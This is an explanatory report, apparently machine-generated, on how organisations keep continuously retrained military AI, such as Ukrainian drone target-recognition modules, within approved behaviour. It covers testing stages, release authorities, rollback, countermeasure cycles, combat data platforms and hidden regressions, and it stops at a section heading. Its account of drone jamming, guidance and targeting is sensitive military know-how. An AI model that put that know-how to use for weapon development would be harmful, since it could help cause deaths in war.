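# Keeping continuously updated military AI within its intended behaviour: what organisations must do

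## What is a continuously updated military AI system?

A continuously updated military AI system is a weapon, sensor or decision aid that relies on a machine-learned model and keeps changing after it enters service. The changes are usually a response to countermeasures, which are anything an enemy does to make a system fail, such as jamming its signals, setting out decoys or draping nets over vehicles. A system that worked in spring may work badly by autumn because of a countermeasure. An update is any change to a fielded system's model, threat data, software or instructions, and every update can introduce a new fault. Whoever fields such a system therefore has to change it quickly and still keep it doing what it was approved to do, which is as much a problem of organisation as of engineering.

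### How a model is trained, fielded and retrained

Ukrainian firms, for example, sell many modules that recognise vehicles from a small drone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes such a module as a chip with software, sometimes with a camera, and usually smaller than a bar of soap. One product distinguishes between infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and can lock on to a target from about a kilometre away.

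Developers train a model to recognise tanks from examples instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes machine learning as working out a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrective feedback for wrong answers. People first collect footage, then mark each vehicle in it and label its type. The model is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a vision model can have hundreds of millions of them. A training program feeds the model a labelled picture, measures how far its answer was from the label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this across the whole collection many times. The result is a file of numbers, and engineers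 generally cannot read any meaning from the individual numbers. To find out how the model behaves, testers mostly have to try it on pictures not used in training.

The choice of pictures matters a good deal. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the American rulebook for operational testing of AI, separates four collections: training data, validation data for tuning the learning process, test data that developers and testers share, and an independent test set. Developers never see the independent set, because a developer who can see the test pictures may, without any dishonesty, keep adjusting the model until it does well on those pictures but not on others. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, also keeps a separate collection, with tanks in different colours, in bushes, under camouflage and under anti-drone nets. CSIS calls this a validation dataset, but Avengers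 uses it to benchmark models, which makes it closer to the American "test" set. In military testing generally, "validation" has the wider meaning of checking that a system does what its users need under realistic conditions.

Developers then load the model on to the module, often after compressing it to fit a small chip. Testers have to allow for the effects of compression, since the compressed model differs slightly from the one that did well in the laboratory. The parameters of a module like this stay fixed in flight. To update the model, units send footage back, people label it, and developers retrain the model by adjusting its parameters with the new data, then send out a new file. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, firms now retrain models with real combat imagery in a secure state-run environment,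 and a related platform offers them millions of labelled frames. Ukrainian developers favour small models partly because they can retrain them fast. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new threat, and then upgrades all the stations remotely.

### Four kinds of change, and one that nobody declares

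The simplest update is new threat data for equipment that looks things up in a list. An aircraft's electronic warfare equipment detects, jams and deceives enemy radar and radio using a mission data file, a library of threat signals and the responses to them. For the vehicle module, the equivalent would be a table of vehicle types to flag as hostile. A person can read and check a new entry, and adding it should not change the other entries.

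Retraining is different because it can change all of a model's parameters at once. A module that has just learned to recognise a new armoured truck may have become worse at recognising an old tank. An error that the new version makes and the previous one did not is called a regression, and it cannot be found by comparing the two files. Training also involves chance, so the same examples can produce different models on different runs, as the Department of Defense warns its testers. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly from within the Pentagon's AI office, therefore treats retraining as a modification like any other, with a request, a review and a record of which version is running where.

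An update can also change the software around the model, such as the code that reads the camera, follows a vehicle from one frame to the next or passes a position to the autopilot. If new camera code sharpens the image, the model receives pictures unlike the ones it learned from, and its answers may change even though the model itself is the same. The Department of Defense guidebook describes code that people write as explicit rules as "just software", to which standard testing methods apply. This is right for the code taken alone, but it leaves out the code's effect on the model.

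The fourth kind is a new model from an outside supplier. This can happen to the vehicle module too, since Ukrainian engineers often build on existing open-source vision models and may swap one for another. The main case is the general-purpose language model. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a January memorandum. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that under the memorandum suppliers' latest models should be ready for deployment within 30 days of their public release. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August only after months of security testing. A first approval naturally takes longer than a version change, but the difference gives an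 idea of how much the process would have to speed up. The 2024 testing manual, with its four collections of data, expressly excludes generative AI.

All four of these changes leave a trace, because somebody issues something. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that leaves none. The paper defines an agent as a model with tools, a memory and a control loop that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. Suppose such an agent maintains the map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group and hands it over from one watch to the next. It passes on both sensor data and its own earlier inferences, without marking which is which. After some weeks, its output depends on memories that did not exist when testers examined it. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory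 would remove the continuity that the navy wanted.

Richard and colleagues base their reasoning on how agents work. They ran no experiment, and the naval agent is an invented example. The military does use many agents, though. The Department of War (2026) reported that users of its GenAI.mil platform had deployed hundreds of thousands of them within six months. The figure does not separate agents that keep a memory from those that don't, and most of the uses are probably clerical.

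### Intended behaviour, and how a system leaves it

A system's intended behaviour consists of the tasks, conditions, error limits and human controls that an authority had in mind when it approved the system. For the vehicle module, this might be to mark military trucks and armoured vehicles by day, over open country and within a kilometre, with at most one false mark in twenty and a human operator confirming each target. Kapusta and colleagues similarly define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope", so the confidence does not extend to use outside that scope.

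A system can depart from its intended behaviour even when every part of it works. Suppose the module marks 90 per cent of military trucks and wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilian ones. Along a stretch of front with 100 trucks of each kind, it produces 90 correct marks and 2 false ones, well inside the limit. The unit then moves to the edge of a town, where 10 military trucks share the roads with 1,000 civilian ones, and the module produces 9 correct marks and 20 false ones. About two-thirds of its marks are now wrong, although its parameters and error rates have not changed.

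This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use. Avengers encountered another form in 2022. The team had trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along those roads, the footage and the models became less useful, although the models themselves had not deteriorated. The drone video that replaced the footage showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes and resolutions.

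### From test to release, and back again

Armed forces usually test in two stages. Developmental testing takes place during engineering. Testers try the model alone, then in a simulation, then with some real hardware attached, and finally in a prototype. If a fault traces back to the model, the team may have to return to the data and start again. Operational testing comes later and examines whether the whole system, including the people who use it, is effective and suitable for its mission. Its results are more credible when the tester is independent of both the developer and the programme trying to field the system. Validation draws on both stages but relies more on operational testing, where conditions are closest to real use.

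Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria, and both from the decision to field a system, which also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. That decision belongs to a release authority, the person or office that may approve an update for use, which is typically outside the test organisation. The authority should have an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system's safety to the evidence for them. This argument is fragile when the system keeps changing. If the tests examined version seven and the units want version eight, someone has to explain why the old results still apply. The Department of Defense guidebook says that continuous retraining makes fixed test configurations "a thing of the past", and it advises programmes to keep the test teams that they would otherwise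 shrink or disband after fielding.

If a release goes wrong, a fielded system can be returned to an earlier version, which is called rollback. American test organisations must support the ability to revert to prior versions or safer modes when performance becomes problematic. Rolling back the module requires that somebody has kept the old file, knows which drones carry which version, and can reach those drones.

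### Stale or untested

In war, rolling back an AI system may restore the version the enemy has already learned to beat. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that AI that nobody updates during a conflict is "going to go stale" and might end up worse than no AI at all. He also warned that a force that rushes systems into the field will discover on the battlefield that they do not work as intended. Older command software received an upgrade every couple of years, which left time for developmental tests, operational tests and a gradual introduction, whereas Shanahan expects AI updates in hours and days.

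The old version fails because the enemy has adapted, but replacing it with an untested version may also cause failures. Leaving the system unchanged is therefore not a safe default, though it often is in civil aviation or medicine. The old version's failures are easier to see. Drone crews notice within days that the module no longer finds tanks under nets, but they may never notice that the new version marks a certain kind of farm lorry once in several hundred flights. Most of the pressure on a release authority probably comes from the failures crews can see. In Ukraine, the adaptation cycle, the time from an enemy's change to a working response at the front, can be so short that it leaves only a few days for testing.

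Shanahan suggests that people in combat units who have a recognised qualification in testing could do some of it there, instead of sending each update back to a central facility. He offered this as an idea to consider, and the testers' independence would be a concern because they would serve in the unit that wants the update.

### Four routes into use

How much of this process an update goes through depends on how it arrives. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) distinguishes four routes by which AI enters military use. The first is official programmes started from the top, with senior sponsors and a budget. The American Project Maven, which detects objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. The second route is exercises such as Talisman Sabre 2025, where allied forces tried out software that fuses sensor data for commanders. Conditions in the exercise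 were realistic but controlled, so a tool may perform better there than it would against a hostile opponent.

Unofficial use by units, which Kreps calls "shadow" adoption, bypasses formal acquisition. Her example is an American soldier in a Pacific exercise who paired a reconnaissance drone with a first-person-view drone to improve targeting, with no directive or training for the tactic. The example is weak because the improvisation, as she describes it, need not have involved AI. Ukrainian soldiers' early reliance on messaging apps is a better example. The apps were convenient but leaked metadata, and in September 2024 the government banned one of them, Telegram, from state-issued devices. The last route is the update in theatre, which is officially approved but made at the pace of the fighting. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, added new features while units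 were using it, in days instead of months.

Kreps classifies how tools get adopted, and a single tool can be adopted in several ways. A ministry may buy the vehicle module through an official programme, its maker may retrain it in theatre every few weeks, and a unit may then load a model that a volunteer has sent over a chat group. The original approval covers the module the ministry bought. Whether it also covers the retrained versions depends on the rules, and the people who gave the approval may not know about the volunteer's model.

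### What an organisational determinant is

Differences of that sort are organisational determinants, meaning matters of structure, authority, staffing, incentives or routine that affect whether a system stays within its intended behaviour. They are distinct from properties of the model, such as the module's tendency to miss tanks in snow. The lack of any pictures of tanks in snow outside the manufacturer is a matter of structure, and whether a tester who finds the fault can stop the release is a matter of authority. A unit may also have no one trained to run a test (staffing) or no habit of recording which version flew (routine). Incentives can be explicit, as in the Pentagon's January memorandum, which, according to Holland & Knight's summary, orders monthly reporting on how fast its priority projects deploy. A rough way to tell organisational determinants from model properties is to imagine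 replacing the model with a better one while the organisation stays the same. If the problem would return with the next update, its source is organisational.

Kapusta and colleagues describe a case where every specialist does the job properly, but the way the work is divided leaves a flaw undetected. A security team checks a robot for familiar software vulnerabilities and finds none. A safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither is responsible for checking whether a doctored image in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews with that flaw.

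## How quickly do countermeasures force drone software to change?

In Ukraine, drone makers adjust software about once a week and make larger changes every month or two. A new way of controlling drones takes a year or more to spread along the front. These rates are rough because the people who quote them measure different things. The dated record of measures and countermeasures is more reliable, and software accounts for only some of the changes in it.

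### Moves and replies, 2022 to 2026

Neither army began the full-scale war with drones built for heavy jamming. Large military drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 did well at first, but were then replaced by small commercial quadcopters and first-person-view (FPV) racing drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. Skydio, an American manufacturer, supplied a model designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected battlefields were Iraq and Afghanistan. Its radio used fixed frequencies. The company told CSIS that Russian jamming cut the drone's links and damaged its reputation among Ukrainian units.

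A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting a strong signal on the same frequency. Jamming works best near the end of a flight, when the drone is closer to the jammer than to its pilot, so Russian units placed small jammers with a range of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. During 2023, Ukrainian pilots responded by changing frequencies and relaying commands through a second drone. Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023), a report from an electronic warfare conference, put Ukrainian losses at the time at five to ten thousand drones a month. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, developers and officials, reports that most FPV drones flew on two frequency bands in 2023. Within two years they used such a wide range of frequencies that jamming units needed many more jammers and still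 left gaps.

The largest documented software change came in spring 2024. Small teams of Ukrainian programmers had written replacement software for the radio receiver and flight controller of ordinary commercial drones, adding encrypted commands and automatic channel switching. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026), a field study of Ukrainian workshops and front-line units, reports that Russian jamming of the control link then stopped bringing down drones in large numbers. Russian forces turned to jamming the video that the drone sends back, which the pilot needs to steer. Ukrainian firms moved the video to other frequencies and sold relay drones, which eased the problem but did not solve it. Russian engineers have recovered the Ukrainian software and are trying to use it.

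Drones could also avoid jamming by doing without radio. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov documented Russian FPV drones that trailed a thin optical fibre, which carried the commands and video and could not be jammed. Ukrainian developers replicated the design within a week, but by the middle of the year the Russian drones were causing serious trouble at the front. Defenders responded with nets, shotguns and small interceptor drones. Russian crews then flew higher and repainted their drones to make them harder to spot, according to Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general writing for the Lowy Institute. *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (The Strategist, 2025) reports that by September 2025 Russia was mass-producing a reconnaissance drone that detects an approaching interceptor and swerves.

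Machine vision developed alongside fibre-optic control. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and flies the last stretch without further commands, so a jammer beside the target has much less effect. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates the first Russian use of the feature, on the Lancet-3 attack drone, to the second half of 2023 and the first Ukrainian demonstrations to March 2024. Opponents can respond with decoys and camouflage, or by jamming the drone earlier in its flight. In summer 2024 a Ukrainian manufacturer complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the target, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. If the pilot loses contact before marking a target, the software has nothing to lock on to.

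In October 2026 Beskrestnov warned that Russian Geran drones, which derive from the Iranian Shahed, could navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, as Murdoch reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reported in December that Russian guided bombs had also become much more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming. However, a countermeasure does not always force a software change. Russia also fitted Shaheds with bigger antennas, which are hardware, and Ukraine's immediate answer was more jammers. It needed roughly twice as many to stop each drone, according to the officials and experts whom Livingstone cites in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (2026).

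### What the published figures measure

Officers, manufacturers and researchers have put the length of the cycle at anything from a week to seven months.

| Who gave the figure | When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Strategist, naming no source | September 2025 | About 7 months in 2022, 5–6 months in 2023, 3–4 months in 2024, 4–6 weeks in early 2025 | How long a new technology lasted before replacement |
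| Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force, in Breaking Defense | 2023 | 8 weeks | Time between one version and the next |
| Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and entrepreneur, in Breaking Defense | 2023 | 2 months | Time until a drone on show is obsolete |
| CSIS, on the Zvook acoustic network | By mid-2025 | About a week | Gathering recordings of one new threat |
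| Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, in Schwennesen and colleagues | March 2026 | A week | Time between design changes at Ukrainian firms |
| Schwennesen and colleagues | 2026 | 6 months on average | The loop from battlefield feedback to improved design |
| Molloy | Mid-2026 | 4–6 weeks | Major modifications to long-range strike drones |
| A participant interviewed by Molloy | Mid-2026 | Weekly | Changes in the contest between drones and interceptors |

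These figures are more consistent than they appear. For 2023, The Strategist reports that technologies lasted five or six months, while Crawford reports a new version every eight weeks. Both can be right if a drone goes through about three versions before something else replaces it. Similarly, a firm can change a design every week but take half a year to produce a substantially better drone.

Yakovenko had a reason to stress speed, because the chief executive of the German arms company Rheinmetall had just compared Ukrainian drone development to playing with Lego. Yakovenko replied that European firms need three to five years to certify even minor upgrades. Only The Strategist's series shows the cycle getting steadily shorter, so its lack of a source matters. Crawford's figure of eight weeks in 2023 and Molloy's of four to six weeks in 2026 suggest a smaller change, though they concern different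 machines. The cycle has probably shortened since 2022, but the claim that it fell from seven months to one is too poorly supported to repeat.

None of the figures quite measures the adaptation cycle, from the enemy's change to a working response at the front, but the dates on record give some rough values. Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drone in one week, but a Ukrainian developer had already built one in 2022. The developer told Molloy that the obstacle was the price of the cable, which was 1,000 dollars for 500 metres. Production of the fibre grew only in 2024 and 2025. In June 2025, fifteen months after Beskrestnov's report, ISW still described Ukraine as racing to catch up with Russian output. Machine vision has taken longer. Both sides had worked on it since at least mid-2023, and three years later pilots still flew most drones by hand. Software on an existing drone can change in days,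 but a response that needs new parts and factories has to wait until those are ready.

### One cycle, stage by stage

Crews notice a countermeasure sooner when they can see it working. If a recognition module misses a truck under a new kind of net, the pilot can still see the truck and knows at once that the module has failed. When a drone goes silent, the cause is harder to identify. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, so a new cause of failure does not stand out. Even at a 15 per cent success rate, a crew will score one hit or none in 20 flights about one time in six by chance. One crew therefore cannot easily tell a new countermeasure from a bad week, but a brigade that pools its crews' results has a better chance.

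Then somebody has to find the cause. The drone may have met Russian or Ukrainian jamming, flown behind a hill or suffered from a pilot's mistake. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, described Ukrainian jamming as a frequent source of interference. A software fault would look much the same from the ground. Some newer systems help by showing signal strength relative to noise, and recent versions of the Ukrainian radio software display interference statistics during the flight.

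For a learned model, the next step is to collect examples of whatever has changed. Developers can collect these only as fast as the enemy supplies them, which is partly why Zvook needs its week. A force can also create its own opportunities to collect data. In late 2026, Russia sent dozens of jet-powered drones against Ukraine in daylight, although they are more effective at night. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that analysts believe the purpose was to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

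Once the examples have labels, retraining a small model is probably the quickest stage. The time needed for testing varies most. In 2024 the American company Shield AI brought its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to a Ukrainian range where seven powerful jammers operated at once. Ukrainian forces waited until it had passed before flying it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located an air defence battery for a rocket strike. That was a demonstration of an expensive aircraft to a prospective customer, whereas Schwennesen and colleagues describe combat itself as the test for cheap drones, after which units discard what does not work.

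Software updates are easy to distribute to equipment with a permanent connection, such as Zvook's stations. Drones are harder to update because technicians load radio software on to individual receivers and flight controllers, and every added feature gives front-line units more to configure. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that makes a recognition module, needs several weeks to a month to adjust it manually for each new type of drone. Drones already in storage presumably keep their old software until a technician changes it or a crew uses them up. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy, so old versions may disappear quickly without a recall.

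A hurried team needs the data, the new file and the installation to update a drone, but it can skip the test and still have a drone that flies.

### How feedback reaches the people who make changes

Most feedback reaches developers informally, through people Schwennesen and colleagues call "fighting technicians". They assemble and repair drones in front-line units, write some of the software, and report results to developers they often know personally, sometimes through family. They share much of this feedback in closed group chats on Discord, Signal or Telegram, and also ask AI language tools about configuration problems.

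Manufacturers also seek feedback. A foreign company has to send people to Ukraine to learn what a Ukrainian workshop may hear from a relative. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits between 2022 and 2024 while they developed a successor to the drone that had failed. ZIR System asks new pilots what gives them trouble and works with drone schools, which teach its module in their courses.

The defence ministry learns mostly from records. Drone pilots earn points for kills, and some targets, such as enemy drone pilots, earn them more. The Strategist describes this scheme and an online platform through which units order weapons, and notes that the resulting data let Kyiv identify the more effective units and collect material for training models. Video from reconnaissance flights also enters Delta, the battlefield information system, where the Avengers team can use it. A soldier told Molloy that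 the aim was to spread whatever works in one unit across the force.

All these channels are better suited to reporting drones that fail than drones that pick the wrong target. Crews have good reason to complain about a lost connection and earn points for hits, but nobody is rewarded for reporting that a module marked a civilian van as a target. Some units may well report such errors anyway, despite the weak incentive. The effect on the next model depends on what can go wrong in retraining.

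### Retraining on the ministry's data

In 2022 the Avengers team could find no product that classified Russian equipment in drone footage, so it first had to build a set of labelled images. Volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling. To keep their work consistent, the team wrote rules on what to record about each image, including its resolution and the season. The team also found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model for all footage. A manufacturer can therefore request images that match its drone's camera and usual altitude, and train a model on them inside the ministry's protected system.

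This also limits the effects of retraining, since a team can update the model for one camera without changing the others. But the team then has more versions to track, and a good test result for one camera is little evidence that the model for another will work.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened its data to companies in stages during 2026. It launched Brave1 Dataroom with the American software company Palantir, starting with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets for firms that build interceptors (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). More than 100 companies had access by 11 June (Hubina, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*, 2026). In August the ministry gave Ukrainian companies access to Avengers Labs, which holds five million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Most of the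 frames come from Delta.

A detection system trained on that collection processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The announcement does not explain how the ministry knows the total number of targets. It also gives no rate of false detections, which matters at least as much as the 70 per cent for a system that helps people choose what to attack. CSIS does report a false detection rate for Zvook, of 1.6 per cent.

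To join Avengers Labs, a company must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, own no business there, be free of sanctions and stay out of the occupied territories. A Cabinet resolution of March 2026 sets out the full terms. The ministry's listed conditions protect the data, and none of them concerns how well a company tests its models. Firms can test and validate models inside Brave1 Dataroom, which gives them better test material than their own footage. But they do the testing themselves, and the arrangement doesn't provide an independent tester.

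Ukraine offered its data to partner countries in March, and Britain became the first to sign on 24 August, according to DroneXL (2026). The British government then invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. Livingstone reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) that Ukraine strips the data of identifying details, releases it after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and does not let British firms download it. The delay is sensible, but it means British developers will train software on data from a front that has already changed. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for target identification and decision support, possibly in places that look nothing like eastern Ukraine.

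### How a module enters service

To sell recognition or guidance modules to the Ukrainian military in quantity, a company must have them codified, which means entered in the military's catalogue in line with NATO standards. The ministry has begun to codify modules separately from the drones that carry them, and to write guidelines for fitting and using them. This suits the industry, because a drone maker can buy an approved module and add it to an existing design. A given combination of module and drone may therefore be new even when both are approved.

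CSIS describes codification as a way to speed up purchasing and gives no test criteria for it. In the first nine months of 2024 Ukraine approved 140 types of drone system and 33 ground robots, or more than four a week, which suggests that checks are brief. Ukraine also has no legal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon, so it has no such legal category to which stricter checks could apply.

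According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*, the government innovation cluster Brave1 funds and codifies weapons, and a scheme called Test in Ukraine tries them out in combat. Combat trials provide the most realistic evidence available, but they expose people nearby to the consequences of a fault, and a short trial can easily miss a rare error.

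Approval can still be slow. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the volunteer technology organisation Dignitas Ukraine, told The Strategist that certifying a mobile workshop for drone repairs took nine months. She called the delay absurd because Dignitas had written the certification criteria itself. Its role in writing them is as troubling as the delay, because it gives an applicant a good deal of control over what the certificate means.

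A system can change after its first check without being checked again. Schwennesen and colleagues found that people sometimes modify systems in the field just before use, changing characteristics that an earlier reviewer examined. Neither CSIS nor the ministry's announcements describe a new check after a module's maker retrains it.

### How well AI guidance works, and how much of it there is

The best-known figures for the benefit of AI guidance come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. CSIS bases the figures on interviews and says that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but it gives no count of flights, and some of the companies it interviewed sell guidance modules.

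The size of the gain is also uncertain. CSIS puts it at three to four times, which fits a starting success rate of 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent it would be seven or eight times. Highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent by hand, so guidance would roughly double their rate. "Success" means arriving within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably hit the tank but perhaps not where the armour is thin.

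CSIS also does not say which flights its interviewees' figures include. Guidance takes over only after the pilot has found and marked a target. Suppose 100 guided drones take off, 40 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 30 of those hit it. The success rate is 75 per cent if only the drones with a marked target are counted, but 30 per cent if every launch is counted. If the interviewees compared guided drones that had a marked target with all manual launches, much of the improvement would come from the difference in counting. Guidance very likely helps, because it removes the dependence on radio when jamming is strongest, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

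ISW, which worked from published statements and news reports, was more sceptical. In June 2025 it concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian developer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". The developer said it worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but quadcopters struggled to get within range and follow moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS, by contrast, gives an average recognition distance of one kilometre in combat. Different cameras and airframes could explain part of the gap. The two sources agree more about quantity than their tone suggests. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equivalent to one for every 200 of the roughly two million drones it built that year.

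Use has grown since then. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence ministry counts dozens of AI and computer vision systems in use at the front, for tasks such as guidance, navigation without satellites and finding camouflaged equipment. The ministry wants computer vision on every front-line drone, which implies that many still lack it. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, June 2026) described drones as still mostly flown by pilots. At about the same time, an interceptor operator told Molloy that manufacturers were working on fully autonomous interceptors but were "not there yet". However, the ministry has reported that its newest interceptors already destroy drones autonomously.

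By the end of the year autonomy had spread further. Russian drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December. According to Kryzhanivska, some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Also on 2 December, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tried AI navigation for a ground robot on a combat mission, which CSIS had described as largely unexplored. In autumn 2026, AI was routinely used to analyse drone video and regularly used for the last part of an attack, while people still did most of the flying. Neither the ministry nor Hunder gives the share of drones that carry AI.

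### Many workshops against a few factories

Crawford described the war to the 2023 conference as a contest between innovation models, with Ukraine working from the bottom up and Russia from the top down. The radio software of 2024 is the best evidence for the Ukrainian model. Aleksandr Barashkov, a Russian developer, saw the need for an encrypted control link in 2023, before Ukraine fielded its own at scale, and his company built one. By his account, the Russian military's procurement authorities ridiculed it. Both sides had the engineering talent, but Russian developers could not get the procurement authorities to accept their work. Russian units kept flying mass-produced drones with badly configured civilian radios, and Ukrainian units set up their jammers to exploit them.

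The Kremlin has since increased its control over the volunteer groups behind much of Russia's drone development. ISW reports that the Kremlin has restricted volunteers' fundraising and kept them from visiting the front, which cuts the link between developers and users. A production centre that the defence ministry set up around one volunteer battalion reportedly produced cheap drones that Ukrainian jammers could easily defeat.

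The fibre-optic drone is a counterexample. Russia fielded it first and in quantity, and Ukraine spent more than a year catching up. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist that the real competition was in producing more, and that innovation was not the decisive factor. Ryan likewise found that Russia adapted to interceptors very quickly and then used its larger industry to spread the adaptation. Watling (2025) observed in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Russia had reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying its drone tactics. But Watling also thinks that Russia has adapted badly in other respects, especially in its dependence on poorly trained infantry.

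Ukraine's approach has drawbacks too. By 2025 its many workshops had produced what The Strategist calls a zoo of incompatible systems, and Molloy says the industry has started to standardise. The ministry founded an AI centre in March 2026, and its head, Danylo Tsvok, wants one operating system to advise everyone from front-line units to strategic command. Some Russians want to move in the opposite direction. Dmitry Rogozin, who leads a technology brigade, has called for direct links between front-line needs, engineers and production. The two models are now closer than the 2023 contrast implies.

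When hundreds of workshops change their own software, a bad version may stay within a few units, but nobody can list all the versions in use. With a single operating system, the military could list every version and stop a release from one place, but any fault that got through would reach the whole force.

### Faulty and withdrawn updates

Very little is public about updates that went wrong. The clearest case is that of the Russian Lancet-3, whose automatic lock-on reportedly malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage published in late January 2024, the drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Western experts soon questioned whether the Lancet-3 could reliably recognise objects. Russian developers were working on fibre-optic drones at the same time. In ISW's view, this was probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

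In the Lancet case, a new feature worked badly, but this was not shown to be a regression because there is no evidence that an earlier version would have hit the vehicle. ISW does not say whether Russia withdrew the feature, repaired it or left it in use. In other documented failures, such as that of Skydio's first drone, the enemy's jamming had advanced beyond what the equipment could handle.

Regressions are likely to go unreported, because an attack drone usually destroys itself along with its software, failed flights are not unusual, and both armies have good reason to hide their faults from each other. The shortage of known regressions is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

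## What can go wrong when a model is retrained on battlefield data?

A retrained model can do better on average and still fail on pictures that the previous version got right. Some of these failures come from the training process. Others come from the footage, and depend on which drones send it back, who labels it and what the enemy puts in front of the camera. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, because armies publish little about faulty updates.

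### Forty new errors behind a better score

Testers might run two versions of the vehicle module on the same 1,000 images. If the old version gets 900 right and the new one 920, the release authority reads that accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 per cent. Comparing the results image by image would also show whether the new version gets any images wrong that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
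|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 60 of the old version's 100 errors but makes 40 new ones, so half of its 80 errors are regressions. The headline figure reflects only the net reduction of 20 errors. It would be the same if the new version had fixed 20 errors and made no new ones, or had fixed all 100 and made 80 new ones.

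It also matters which 40 images are affected. Suppose 800 of the images show a military vehicle, which the module should mark, and 200 show a civilian one, which it should leave alone. The old version missed 96 military vehicles and wrongly marked 4 civilian ones. The new version's overall score is 92 per cent whichever images the 40 regressions involve. If they are all tanks of a type that the enemy has withdrawn from the front, they do little harm. If they are all civilian vans, the new version wrongly marks 44 of the 200 civilian vehicles, or 22 per cent, up from 2 per cent.

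An organisation can find the regressions only if it has kept the test images and either the old model or its answer to each image. The two percentages alone are not enough. Once testers have the list, somebody has to sort the 40 images by what they show, which doesn't take long.

### Regressions between versions

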